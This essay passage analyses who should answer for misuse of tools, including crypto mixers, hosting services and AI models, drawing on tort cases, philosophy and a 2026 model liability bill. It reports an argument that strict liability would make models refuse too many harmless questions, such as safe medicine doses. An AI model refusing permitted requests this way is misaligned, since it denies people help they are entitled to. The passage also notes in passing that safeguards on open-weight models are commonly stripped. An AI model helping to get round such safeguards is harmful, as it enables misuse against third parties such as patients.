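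*Van Loon* concerned the status of the programs and did not clear the people who wrote them. Prosecutors in New York had charged Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025, a jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*.

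The name of that offence is misleading because, before the trial, prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had needed a licence. They relied instead on a part of the same statute that bans transmitting money known to come from crime. The conviction therefore depended on what Storm knew and on whether running Tornado Cash amounted to transmitting money.

Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. His lawyers argue that his work was lawful because the service never took custody of users' money, while prosecutors say he profited from laundering, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge had not ruled as of late August 2026 and had set a retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years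 in prison. Storm also faces up to five years for his existing conviction, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him.

Storm's lawyers have cited the Supreme Court's ruling for the internet provider Cox. Tornado Cash does have lawful uses, but *Cox* was a civil copyright case. *Falcone*, the case about sugar for illegal stills, may suit Storm better, because the Court held that sellers who knew of a crime had not necessarily joined a conspiracy to commit it. However, the sugar sellers had no continuing role in running the stills. If Storm kept running the website after he knew that hackers were using the service, he looks more like the host that renewed the attacker's rental, except that he could not have closed the pools.

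Profit alone would be a poor way to separate the guilty from the innocent here. According to The Block, court documents show that Chainalysis, which helped the government trace the money, earned fees as a relayer in 2022. Storm calls this a double standard. It would be one if earning fees from the service were the crime, but the charges also require knowledge and an agreement.

Dutch judges were less willing to excuse developers who had given up control. They convicted Alexey Pertsev, another of the developers, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months. Pertsev argued that he couldn't stop criminals from using pools that ran by themselves. The judges answered that the pools worked as he and his colleagues had designed them, and that the developers could have built in ways to prevent abuse. He appealed, and a court released him under electronic monitoring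 in February 2025 while he prepared his case.

The Dutch reasoning is persuasive about choices the developers made once they knew about the laundering, but it goes too far if it means that anyone who gives up control must answer for every later misuse. The compiler's volunteers and Zimmermann also gave up control. Responsibility should depend on whether the makers could have kept some control without destroying the tool's value to honest users, and whether they knew enough when they gave it up to see that they should keep it. For a mixer, the answer is disputed. Its developers could have screened deposits against lists of stolen funds, but a system that someone could later alter would also have exposed honest users to whoever controlled it.

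A programmer who publishes a mixer and then leaves has done roughly what Zimmermann did. One who keeps running the website, sees stolen money arriving and promotes the service has made further choices, and each can be wrong even if publishing the code was not. The DeFi Education Fund warned the court that Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer", according to Crypto Valley Journal. The warning overstates the danger if the conviction depends on his running the service, but it is fair if a court treats writing the code for the pools as enough to convict.

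Legislation could make the distinction clearer. In July 2025, the House of Representatives voted 294 to 134 to pass the Clarity Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill that included protection for developers who do not control customers' money. The bill stalled in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when 49 senators voted to advance it and 50 voted against, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). A narrower bill to protect developers from prosecution came in February 2026. A Justice Department official said in August 2025 that writing code "without ill intent" is not a crime, but a later administration can change that policy.

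### Europe's duties for open-source organisations

Cryptography libraries can also contribute to attacks by failing. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used library OpenSSL that let strangers read fragments of a server's memory. Intruders reportedly used it to break into an American hospital company and steal the records of 4.5 million patients. The flaw was a programming error that better coding or review could have prevented.

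The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires commercial manufacturers to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities. It places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. Individual volunteers are not stewards. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators can't fine stewards for breaches. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027.

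None of these duties requires a steward to find out who uses its software or to refuse anyone. A foundation that supported the hospital attacker's cryptography library would have to handle a reported flaw properly, but the Act would not require it to stop extortionists from using a working library. This division is sensible because maintainers can fix a flaw for every user who installs the update, but they cannot withdraw the library from the attacker alone.

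## Profit from the tool and benefit to the public

The Cyber Resilience Act puts heavier duties on companies that sell software than on foundations that support free software, even though a flaw in either kind of software can be equally dangerous to a hospital. Companies can usually afford more, but many people would also call the difference fair because companies make money from their products. In the hospital case, suppose the hosting company and the model's developer charge their customers, while the compiler's volunteers and the cryptography library's maintainers earn nothing. It seems natural to ask the two businesses for compensation, but the public may gain far more from a tool than its maker earns, which is a reason not to charge the maker for all the harm.

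### Whoever takes the reward should pay

In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine travelling along an English road set fire to a haystack. The owner had run the engine with all reasonable care, but the Court of Appeal still held him liable. Ramakrishnan quotes the court's reasoning that the owner of a profitable machine ought to pay for the damage it does. If the profits could not cover the damage, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

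Railways had done better in *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company* (1860), where locomotive sparks had burned a wood beside the line. The appeal judges held that the company was not liable without negligence, because Parliament had authorised it to run locomotives. They did not rely on how much the company earned. Wilde's *Railway Sparks* describes how railway interests in Parliament obstructed attempts to introduce strict liability by statute.

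Under enterprise liability, the modern legal version of the argument, a business should treat the injuries its operations typically cause as a running cost, like wages or fuel, and recover that cost through its prices. In the American case *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunk coastguard sailor returning to his ship at night opened the valves of a dry dock and damaged the dock. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because an enterprise should answer for accidents characteristic of its activities. The coastguard made no profit from the ship, so Friendly's version bases liability on an organisation's activities rather than its profits.

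Extortion is arguably characteristic of renting out servers, since a large host can be sure that some customers will try it. But the sailor was part of the crew, while the attacker was a customer pursuing his own ends. If that difference didn't matter, telephone companies would have to pay for every fraud committed by phone.

### Benefiting from somebody else's wrong

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, a relative of enterprise liability in moral philosophy, people who innocently benefit from a wrong can owe something to the victim. Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, defends it with a story about a hedge. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to trim her hedge into a peacock. Her enemy swaps the note, so the gardener trims her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour is delighted, because he had meant to order the same peacock for £1,000 but had forgotten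 to post the letter. Butt thinks the neighbour should give her the money, although he reports that audiences divide sharply over the case.

The neighbour did nothing wrong before he came home. Butt argues that he still owes the victim compensation because he can't consistently condemn the trick and keep what it brought him, when giving it up would leave him no worse off than he would have been without the trick. The duty arises when the wrongdoer can't pay, and it ends once the victim has recovered her loss. Butt leaves open whether the state should enforce it.

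An earlier paper, Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice*, compares benefit with the ability to help as grounds for a duty. Each of four islanders needs 200 kilos of a crop to survive the year. One of them tries to divert an underground river to water her own land, but botches it. She and a second islander lose everything, and she kills herself. The misdirected water raises a third islander's harvest from 200 kilos to 400, while the hardest-working islander grows 700 as usual. If only the ability to help mattered, the hardest worker should feed the survivor who has nothing. Butt thinks the islander with the accidental surplus has the stronger duty.

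Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, argues that we should reject the beneficiary pays principle as implausible. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, sets out two common objections: the principle burdens people who are not responsible for the wrong, and it arbitrarily favours some victims. If two patients suffer the same injury in separate attacks, and only one attack happens to enrich a bystander, only that attack's victim has a beneficiary to seek compensation from.

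Couto answers the first objection partly by pointing out that strict liability also burdens people who are not at fault. In Couto's example, someone pushes a woman in front of a careful motorcyclist, and because of her injuries she misses a job interview and a weaker candidate gets the job. Strict liability would make the motorcyclist pay, and the beneficiary-pays principle would make the successful candidate pay. Couto argues that people who accept strict liability because the motorcyclist is causally connected to the injury have some reason to accept the beneficiary-pays principle too. This is a good reply to them, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks both rules are unfair.

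### Free tools and flat fees

Toolmakers would owe very little under the beneficiary-pays principle, because it covers only gains from the wrong itself. Suppose the attacker paid the hosting company $60 in rent and the patient's injury cost $400,000. The company would owe at most the $60, and the volunteers would owe nothing. Firms that restore files after ransomware attacks may gain far more from this attack than any of the four suppliers, but they earn their fees by helping, and Butt's principle covers only benefits that flow automatically from the wrong.

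Enterprise liability goes further because it also counts the profits from lawful customers. The internet provider Cox charged its subscribers the same fee whether or not they copied music illegally, which helped it avoid vicarious liability. The flat fee would be no defence under a broad rule of enterprise liability, because any provider that serves the public will inevitably serve some infringers. But it's hard to see why profits from people who do nothing wrong should make Cox answerable for the few who do. A seller that depends on criminals, as the morphine company did, is different because it has a reason to want the crimes to continue.

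A tool's price is also an unreliable guide to what its maker gains. Apple gives away its compiler so that programmers will write software for the devices it profits from. A volunteer may gain a reputation and perhaps a job, but no money to pay a patient. The fairness argument in *Powell v Fall* therefore applies to Apple but hardly at all to the volunteer.

If we should suppress any activity whose profits can't cover its damage, we should suppress every free compiler that ever contributes to a crime, because the volunteers who write it make no profit. This test is mistaken because it counts only the maker's profit and leaves out the tool's value to everyone else.

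### When the maker captures little of the value

In economics, an externalised benefit is a gain to people who don't pay the maker for it. A good compiler benefits everyone who uses software built with it, and its makers can't practically bill them all. We also wouldn't want them to have an unlimited right to try. Butt retells a story about the philosopher David Hume, who went to court over a bill for house repairs he had never ordered.

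Suppose a company would earn $10 million from a tool, after every cost except liability. Other people would gain $50 million, and criminals would on average use the tool to do $20 million of harm. Assume for now that no reasonable precaution would reduce the harm. Releasing the tool would leave society $40 million better off, since 10 + 50 − 20 = 40. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how three rules would affect the company's decision.

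| Rule | What the maker does | Maker | Rest of the public | Victims | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Withdraws the tool, because releasing it would lose 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence | Releases it | 10 | 50 | −20 | 40 |
| Strict liability with a subsidy of 50 | Releases it | 10 − 20 + 50 = 40 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 0, after compensation | 40 |

The last row assumes that the public pays for the subsidy through taxes. Any subsidy above $10 million would persuade this maker to release the tool, but the full $50 million matters when makers also decide how much to supply.

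More generally, let *b* be the maker's own gain, *e* the externalised benefit and *h* the harm. Society is better off with the tool if *b* + *e* > *h*. A strictly liable maker releases it only if *b* > *h*, so it will withdraw some worthwhile tools. A careful maker under a negligence rule releases it whenever *b* > 0, which can be just as bad. If the externalised benefit were $5 million instead of $50 million, releasing the tool would cost society $5 million, but the maker would still do it. A court could in principle call the release itself negligent, but *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that courts rarely judge a whole activity that way, probably because they lack the information. A strictly liable maker with a subsidy of *e* releases the tool exactly when *b* + *e* > *h*, which is when society is better off with it.

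Ramakrishnan favours negligence over a general rule of strict liability because developers can't charge for all the benefits their models bring. One example is the coding tutor whose pupil becomes a thief. Another is a model that makes sending email far more efficient, which lets a criminal spread malicious software to many more computers. Strict liability would make the developers pay in both cases, even though most pupils never steal and most people send email for lawful reasons. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for foundation models than for narrow ones, because a general-purpose technology is especially likely to bring benefits that its maker can't charge for. Vaccines may be a precedent, since Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some useful ones off the market.

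### Subsidies and particular answers

Shavell and Weil had already proposed a different remedy: keep strict liability and pay makers separately for the good they do. Shavell's example is a firm that blasts rock. Each job does $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefit to outsiders, so the firm should pay the difference, $4,000. It would pay $5,000 under strict liability and nothing under negligence. Combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy brings the firm's net payment to $4,000.

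Shavell acknowledges that which of the two unsubsidised rules is better depends on the numbers. With $20 million of harm and $50 million of externalised benefit, the maker in the earlier example ought to receive $30 million. Negligence charges the maker nothing, which is $30 million off, and strict liability charges $20 million, which is $50 million off. The subsidised rule is still the best of the three in theory, but if nobody pays the subsidy, negligence is better for a tool like this one.

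Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, doubts that strict liability would usually force useful AI off the market, because developers will instead make their systems much safer if they can do so without making them much less useful. If a $3 million safeguard cut the harm in the example from $20 million to $5 million, the strictly liable maker would earn 10 − 3 − 5 = $2 million, so it would add the safeguard and release the tool. A negligence rule would have the same effect only if a court would find it careless to omit the safeguard. Shavell stresses that courts overlook many precautions, such as how well a firm trains its staff, whereas a strictly liable firm has a reason to take any precaution that saves more than it costs.

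Weil also calls an exemption from liability a badly targeted subsidy, and on this point the criticism is convincing. The exemption is worth as much to the maker as the harm it doesn't have to pay for. The maker of a tool that does $20 million of harm gets four times as much help as the maker of one that does $5 million, even if both tools benefit the public equally. Weil prefers grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such programmes.

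Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change a developer's reasons for refusing a particular request. Suppose a developer earns one cent by answering a question about code, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $50,000 loss. The expected liability is five cents, so the developer does better by refusing, even if an answer is worth 20 cents to other people. A grant of $100 million a year makes no difference, because the developer receives it either way. Ramakrishnan argues that, for the same reason, a strictly liable developer would make its model refuse far too many questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

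A payment of more than four cents for each answer would solve this problem but create others. Officials would have to decide what every type of answer was worth, and developers would have a reason to encourage pointless questions. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* argues that liability has an advantage over a tax because the state only has to make injurers pay for the harm that occurs, rather than estimate it in advance. But courts don't assess the good a model has done, so officials would have to estimate it in advance to set a subsidy.

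Under negligence, courts still need estimates, since they can't decide whether an answer was justified without some idea of what such answers are worth. Developers also still have some reason to refuse requests, because even careful ones face lawsuits. But a court has to estimate the value of only the few answers that end in litigation, and it doesn't have to put a price on them. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore strong for tools that respond to millions of different requests. It is weaker for a tool with few uses, such as blasting explosives, where officials could calculate a subsidy per job. Some scholars would instead limit strict liability to a model's most dangerous capabilities.

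### Who pays for everyone's gain

In the example, negligence leaves society $40 million better off and the victims $20 million worse off. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), where a steam boiler exploded and crashed into a neighbour's buildings, a New York judge said that modern life needs factories and railways, and that the injured neighbour receives his compensation "by the general good, in which he shares".

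*The Domain of Torts* argues that American courts still reason in roughly this way when a risky activity benefits the public. If an airline passenger's briefcase falls on someone, courts ask whether the airline took every precaution worth its cost. They are stricter when only the defendant benefits. In the article's example, a father hires a bouncy castle for his daughter's party, and a gust of wind carries it onto a neighbour's porch. The expected damage was only $20, but if such castles are unusual in the neighbourhood, he should pay for the full $2,000 of damage, however much the children enjoyed the castle. American law isn't uniform on this, though. Simons (2009) notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* no longer treats an activity's value to the community as a reason against strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

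The judge's answer in *Losee* is a poor one for the person who is hurt. Suppose the $50 million benefit is split evenly among 50 million people and the $20 million of harm falls evenly on 20 of them. Each person gains a dollar, but those 20 also lose a million dollars each, so they bear all the harm of a tool that benefits everyone. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may refuse some victims compensation to avoid suppressing a valuable activity. Even if that is right, it explains only why the maker shouldn't pay, and doesn't justify everyone else keeping their dollar while the victims go uncompensated.

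If those who benefit from a tool should pay for its harm in proportion to their benefit, the public should pay most of it. The maker receives $10 million of the $60 million in benefits, or a sixth, so it would pay about $3.3 million of the $20 million in harm. The public would pay the remaining $16.7 million. Victims would then recover all their losses, and the maker would still earn about $6.7 million, so it would release the tool.

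A compensation fund can approximate this division. The United States set one up for childhood vaccines in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for it, and people with certain injuries can claim without proving that anyone was careless. New Zealand has gone much further. Since 1974 it has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of who caused them, and in return it bars most lawsuits for damages.

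A fund for misuse would be harder to run than one for vaccines if it covered only injuries that a particular kind of tool helped cause. The hospital's patient might have to show how much the model contributed to the attack, which is part of what makes a lawsuit difficult. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a public scheme, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but doubts that it should cover only injuries caused by AI. A patient whose attacker used no AI would have the same injury and need.

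A fund that relieves makers of most of the cost also weakens their reasons to be careful. For this reason, Weil objects to copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of American nuclear operators, required them to insure up to the cap and left the public to bear the rest. Weil thinks such a scheme makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate people, not to reduce catastrophic risks. The $3 million safeguard, for example, would prevent $15 million of harm, but a maker that pays for only a sixth of the harm would save only $2.5 million by adding it, and so would leave it out. The fund would therefore need the power to recover its payments from makers that neglect reasonable precautions, or to charge them more in advance.

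## Dividing responsibility among several links

Without a public fund, a patient has to collect from those who contributed to the injury, and several of them may be at fault. Suppose the hosting company left a complaint unread and the model's developer ignored a staff report that the model's refusals were easy to get around. Each company can then blame the other and the attacker.

### Many hands

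The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where large teams build software partly from other people's code. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019) explain in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* that Nissenbaum relaxed two traditional conditions for responsibility. A person's act need only be one significant cause of the harm, and carelessness can take the place of intent.

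People who are among many contributors often say that someone else would have done the same. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse works for one of them, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible.

Thompson also recommends looking at who designed an organisation, not only at who made the last mistake in it. Suppose the hosting company published an address for complaints but never gave anyone the job of reading them. The manager who set it up that way is more to blame than the employees who left the complaints unread. Thompson would have organisations appoint particular people to find and correct such defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. This is harder along a chain of suppliers, because nobody has authority over the host, the developer and the library's maintainers together.

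Braham and van Hees distinguish cases where nobody is responsible for an outcome from cases where different people are responsible for different features of it. The hospital case is of the second kind. The attacker is to blame for the extortion, the host for keeping a reported customer online, and the developer for leaving a known weakness in place.

No one in the chain becomes less blameworthy because others are also to blame, and the same is true of Stringer and Omar in Blomberg's example. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman had already argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that blame is not a fixed quantity that people divide between them. A small contribution may reduce a supplier's blame, as it does in Lepora and Goodin's formula, but it would reduce it just as much if the other causes were accidents. Compensation is different because it is a fixed sum that the defendants have to divide.

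### Who should put things right

Miller (2001), in *Distributing responsibilities*, asks who has a special duty to remedy a bad situation. The political philosopher David Miller was mainly interested in poor countries, and thought several kinds of connection to the people in need could create such a duty. Dzah, in a thesis on the theory, lists the six connections in Miller's 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, and Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, defines each of them. They point to different people in the hospital case:

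| Connection | Meaning | Who has it most clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributed to the situation, perhaps innocently | The attacker and all four suppliers |
| Outcome | The situation counts as the result of their own agency, even if they are not to blame | The attacker, and arguably the host |
| Moral | Is to blame for the situation | The attacker, the host and the developer |
| Capacity | Is especially able to remedy it | The developer, if it is rich, or the state |
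| Benefit | Gains from the victim's situation | The attacker, if the hospital paid |
| Community | Has a shared tie with the victim | The patient's fellow citizens |

Dzah reads Miller as giving the six connections equal weight. On that reading, the careless host would have a stronger duty than the patient's neighbours because it has more of them. But being to blame for the injury would count for no more than being the patient's fellow citizen, which is hard to accept. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, raises the related objection that states which caused and are to blame for another country's deprivation might escape the duty to remedy it. Here, the host could escape its duty because the developer is wealthy.

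*The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019) quotes Miller's warning that capacity combines how effectively someone can help with how much of a burden helping would place on them. A hospital can treat the patient most effectively, while a rich developer can most easily afford the treatment. It therefore makes sense to separate the duty to help from the duty to pay, so that the hospital treats the patient at once and the host and the developer reimburse it afterwards. Miller's list is useful for finding everyone with a reason to help, but a court cannot use it to work out how much each of them owes.

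Iris Marion Young, another political philosopher, thought that the search for culprits often leaves out people who should help prevent the next harm. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the clothing trade as an example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. Managers who abuse workers are guilty in the ordinary sense. But shutting one factory does little, because others open under the same commercial pressure. Under Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions sustain an unjust system therefore shares a duty to change it, without being blamed for it. They can carry out that duty only by acting together.

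The fuller version, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), offers four tests to help people decide how much to do: their power over the system, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act collectively. Large hosting companies have the most power over how easily criminals can rent servers, and they are privileged because they profit from quick sign-ups with few checks. Hospitals and patients have the strongest interest in change. Trade associations are able to act collectively, since they could circulate warnings so that a customer suspended by one host cannot move to another that afternoon.

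Young also expects victims to act, so hospitals should keep good backups, even though neglecting them doesn't excuse the attacker or the host. The weakness of her approach is that a duty shared by everyone can distract from one party's particular fault. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it leads us to play down the culpability of American voters who re-elected a government during the Iraq war. In the hospital case, an industry-wide plan to share warnings would be worthwhile, but the host would still have to answer for not reading the complaint.

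### One loss of $10 million

Now suppose the police catch the attacker, who has no money. A jury values the victim's loss at $10 million and puts 80% of the fault on the attacker, 15% on the host and 5% on the developer. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from any one of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. The table, in millions of dollars, assumes that the two companies split the attacker's unpaid share in proportion to their fault.

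| Rule | Host pays | Developer pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Joint and several liability | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Joint and several liability, but the host has only $1 million | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Moving from several to joint and several liability gives the victim $8 million more, with $6 million coming from the host and $2 million from the developer. In the last row, the developer has a twentieth of the fault but pays nine-tenths of the loss. That seems unfair to the developer, but under several liability the victim, who did nothing wrong, would bear at least four-fifths of the loss.

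The percentages compare how badly the parties behaved, not how much of the harm each could have prevented. If reading the complaint would have stopped the attack, the host's carelessness was a cause of the entire $10 million in harm. Several liability also gives the host less reason to be careful, as a compensation fund can, because the host would not spend $2 million to prevent an attack if its share of the damages were only $1.5 million.

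Several liability works especially badly when one defendant's fault was failing to guard against another's crime. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Supreme Court, 2013), a motel had hired a convicted felon as a maintenance man without checking his record and given him a master keycard. He left after two days, and the motel neither took the card back nor deactivated it. About a month after being hired, he robbed and murdered a guest, James Santelli. Four armed robberies had taken place at the motel in under four years. A jury assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the motel's owner and 1% to Santelli, so the owner owed $41,400 of a $2.07 million loss. The trial judge found that split contrary to the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on it, and the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the order.

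A second jury might choose fairer percentages, but it would probably still assign most of the blame to the murderer. Dividing blame this way means that the person who should have prevented a crime has to pay less when the crime is more wicked.

Section 14 of the volume on apportionment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* avoids this result. Anyone who is liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. If the rule applied only to the host, the host would owe 15% plus 80%, or $9.5 million, and the developer would owe $500,000. The rule fits a motel better than a host, because a motel has a recognised duty to protect its guests, while a hosting company has no relationship with a hospital's patients. The patient would have to persuade a court that the complaint gave the host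 a duty to protect the customer's likely victims.

Santelli's estate and Indiana's trial lawyers asked the state's supreme court to adopt that rule (Indiana Courts, 2013). The court declined because an Indiana statute normally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Utah's supreme court likewise lets juries assign part of the fault to deliberate wrongdoers (Justia). Other American states keep joint and several liability only for defendants above a certain share of the fault, often half. Neither company in the example would reach that threshold, because the criminal bears most of the fault.

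Assigning percentages of responsibility to AI companies will be difficult. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would base each party's share on how specific its intentions were and what it could foresee, with joint and several liability where nobody can separate the contributions. Hilbert also suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, which can require each contributor to prove that it caused only part of the harm. That would help victims, because the companies hold most of the records. But Hilbert's claim that everyone who helps "raise an AI" has a duty of care is too broad, because it would extend to people who could not have affected the outcome.

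Goldberg and Zipursky complain that the *Restatement* turns questions about whether a distant party is responsible at all into questions about dividing the damages. Their complaint is most serious under joint and several liability. A jury may think it is letting the compiler's volunteers off lightly by giving them 1% of the fault, when that 1% could cost them $10 million. A court should therefore decide whether the volunteers did anything wrong before it asks a jury to divide the fault.

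### Where responsibility stops partway

Several doctrines in product liability law end a supplier's responsibility partway along the chain. Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product, unless the maker was substantially involved in designing that product.

California's highest court relied on similar reasoning in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). Patrick O'Neil served on an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and later died of an asbestos-related cancer. Crane and another company had supplied valves and pumps for the ship about twenty years before he served, but the asbestos that allegedly harmed him came from insulation and replacement parts made by other companies. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to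 the harm, or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination of products.

The cryptography library's maintainers are in a good position under this doctrine, because they made a sound component and had no part in the attacker's program. The developer's position is less clear because its model helped the attacker write parts of the program, whereas a valve cannot help anyone fit it into a ship. A court might call that participation, though the developer would reply that none of its employees knew about the design.

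Wolf and colleagues reach a similar result in ethics. To judge how responsible software makers are for misuse, they ask how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much its makers know about or control its future users, and whether its purpose is general or special. They note that a paint manufacturer is not to blame for a racist sign, but they would reconsider if one of its sprays became a favourite for graffiti and it did nothing. Their first test, closeness to hardware, is the least convincing when applied beyond software. Control over users explains differences in responsibility better, because a hosting company rents out the hardware itself yet can cut off a customer more easily than most programmers can.

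Two other doctrines concern warnings. A bulk supplier, such as a company that delivers chemicals by the tanker, usually can't label the small containers that customers buy, so it may meet its duty by warning the business that repackages the chemicals. The informed-intermediary doctrine lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn people further down the chain. California's highest court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that this reliance must be reasonable, so a supplier can't assume that a customer will pass on a warning if the supplier has reason to think otherwise.

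Warnings do little to prevent deliberate misuse, since the attacker already knows that extortion is harmful. But the requirement of reasonable reliance is useful. Under it, a developer that sells access to its model through a reputable company might fairly leave customer screening to that company. On the facts alleged, Alcolac could not reasonably have relied on a shell company to do the same.

The last of these doctrines protects a manufacturer when somebody substantially alters its product and the alteration causes the injury. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a teenager injured his hand in a plastics machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, despite evidence that the company knew what the employer was doing. Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen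 the change. That test is better because a company that knows customers routinely remove a guard can often design one that is harder to remove.

AI companies face the same issue with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning is more than ordinary use because it changes a model's capabilities, and that liability should therefore depend on who controls the changes. European law also sometimes treats a fine-tuner as the model's provider. Holding the fine-tuner responsible is fair when they add a dangerous ability nobody expected, but less fair when they remove safeguards the developer knew were easy to remove.

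### Contracts and a model bill

Companies can also move liability by contract. Suppose the attacker used the model through a small firm's coding assistant, and the firm had agreed to indemnify the developer, which means covering whatever the developer had to pay. The patient never signed that agreement, so the patient can still sue the developer. If the developer pays $2.5 million and the firm has $200,000, enforcing the clause will bankrupt the firm and recover less than a tenth of the money.

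Such clauses have a legitimate use, because the small firm may know its customers better than the developer does, and the risk of having to pay gives it a reason to check them. But the firm cannot retrain the model or inspect the developer's tests, so a clause that makes it pay for the developer's own carelessness charges it for harm it could not have prevented.

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model for American states. The Act would void every clause that indemnifies a frontier developer. This goes further than necessary, because it would also void a small deployer's promise to cover losses caused by its own misconduct. The developer could still seek a contribution from a careless firm, which would then pay according to its part in the harm.

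The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If the model was defective and caused harm, developers, distributors and deployers in its "value chain" would be jointly and severally liable, to the extent that their conduct was a proximate cause. Courts would divide the cost among them by considering their causal roles, contribution to the defect, access to information and closeness to the harm. Weak safeguards against foreseeable misuse would count towards a finding that the model was defective.

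This would give the hospital's patient a much better claim against the developer but would divide the loss strangely. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses the model, even for their own purposes, so the attacker is one. The host is not in the value chain, because it rented out an ordinary server and had nothing to do with the model. In a state that otherwise uses several liability, the developer, with 5% of the fault, could owe the full $10 million, while the host, with 15%, would owe at most $1.5 million. The bill lets the developer recover contributions only from others in the value chain, so the developer would need another law to recover anything from the host. A court could avoid this result by reading "to the extent" as a limit on what each company owes, but that would undo much of the joint liability the bill is meant to create.

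Its rule on alteration is also strict. A developer escapes liability only by proving that someone changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. People commonly strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so publishers of these models could rarely use this defence. The bill has no exemption for small developers, so a volunteer who maintains a sufficiently capable model could owe as much as a large company. Limiting joint liability to companies that neglected a precaution they could afford, and letting them recover money from careless suppliers outside the value chain, would protect victims and be fairer to everyone else.

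## Who answers for the misuse of foundation models

The Future of Life Institute's bill would put a large developer and a two-person start-up in the same "value chain", although they can see and prevent different things. In the hospital case, the attacker used the developer's own service, so no start-up was involved. Often, though, there are other companies between the developer and the user. A developer trains the model, another company fine-tunes it for a trade such as insurance, a deployer builds the result into a product, and a customer types a request.

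### What each company can see and stop

A developer can host its model on computers it controls and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) for others to run.

| Link in the chain | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its model | Its own test results and the requests that pass through its computers | Particular answers, accounts or deployers; it can also withdraw the model |
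| Developer that publishes the weights | Its own test results | Almost nothing after release |
| Fine-tuner | The examples it trains on and how the altered model performs | Its own changes, if they make the model more dangerous |
| Deployer | Who its customers are and what its product is for | Uses outside that purpose, and customers who misbehave |
| User | The user's own plans | The misuse itself |

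Suppose an extortionist uses a coding assistant that a small firm has built on a hosted model. The requests pass through the model developer's computers, but they arrive under the firm's account, mixed with those of its honest customers. The firm has the extortionist's payment details but may know little about which crimes the model could help with. The developer could cut off the whole firm, but that would be like cutting off a family's internet because one member pirates music. It would do better to require the firm to attach an anonymous number to each customer's requests. The developer could then report the extortionist's number to the firm, and the firm could close that one account.

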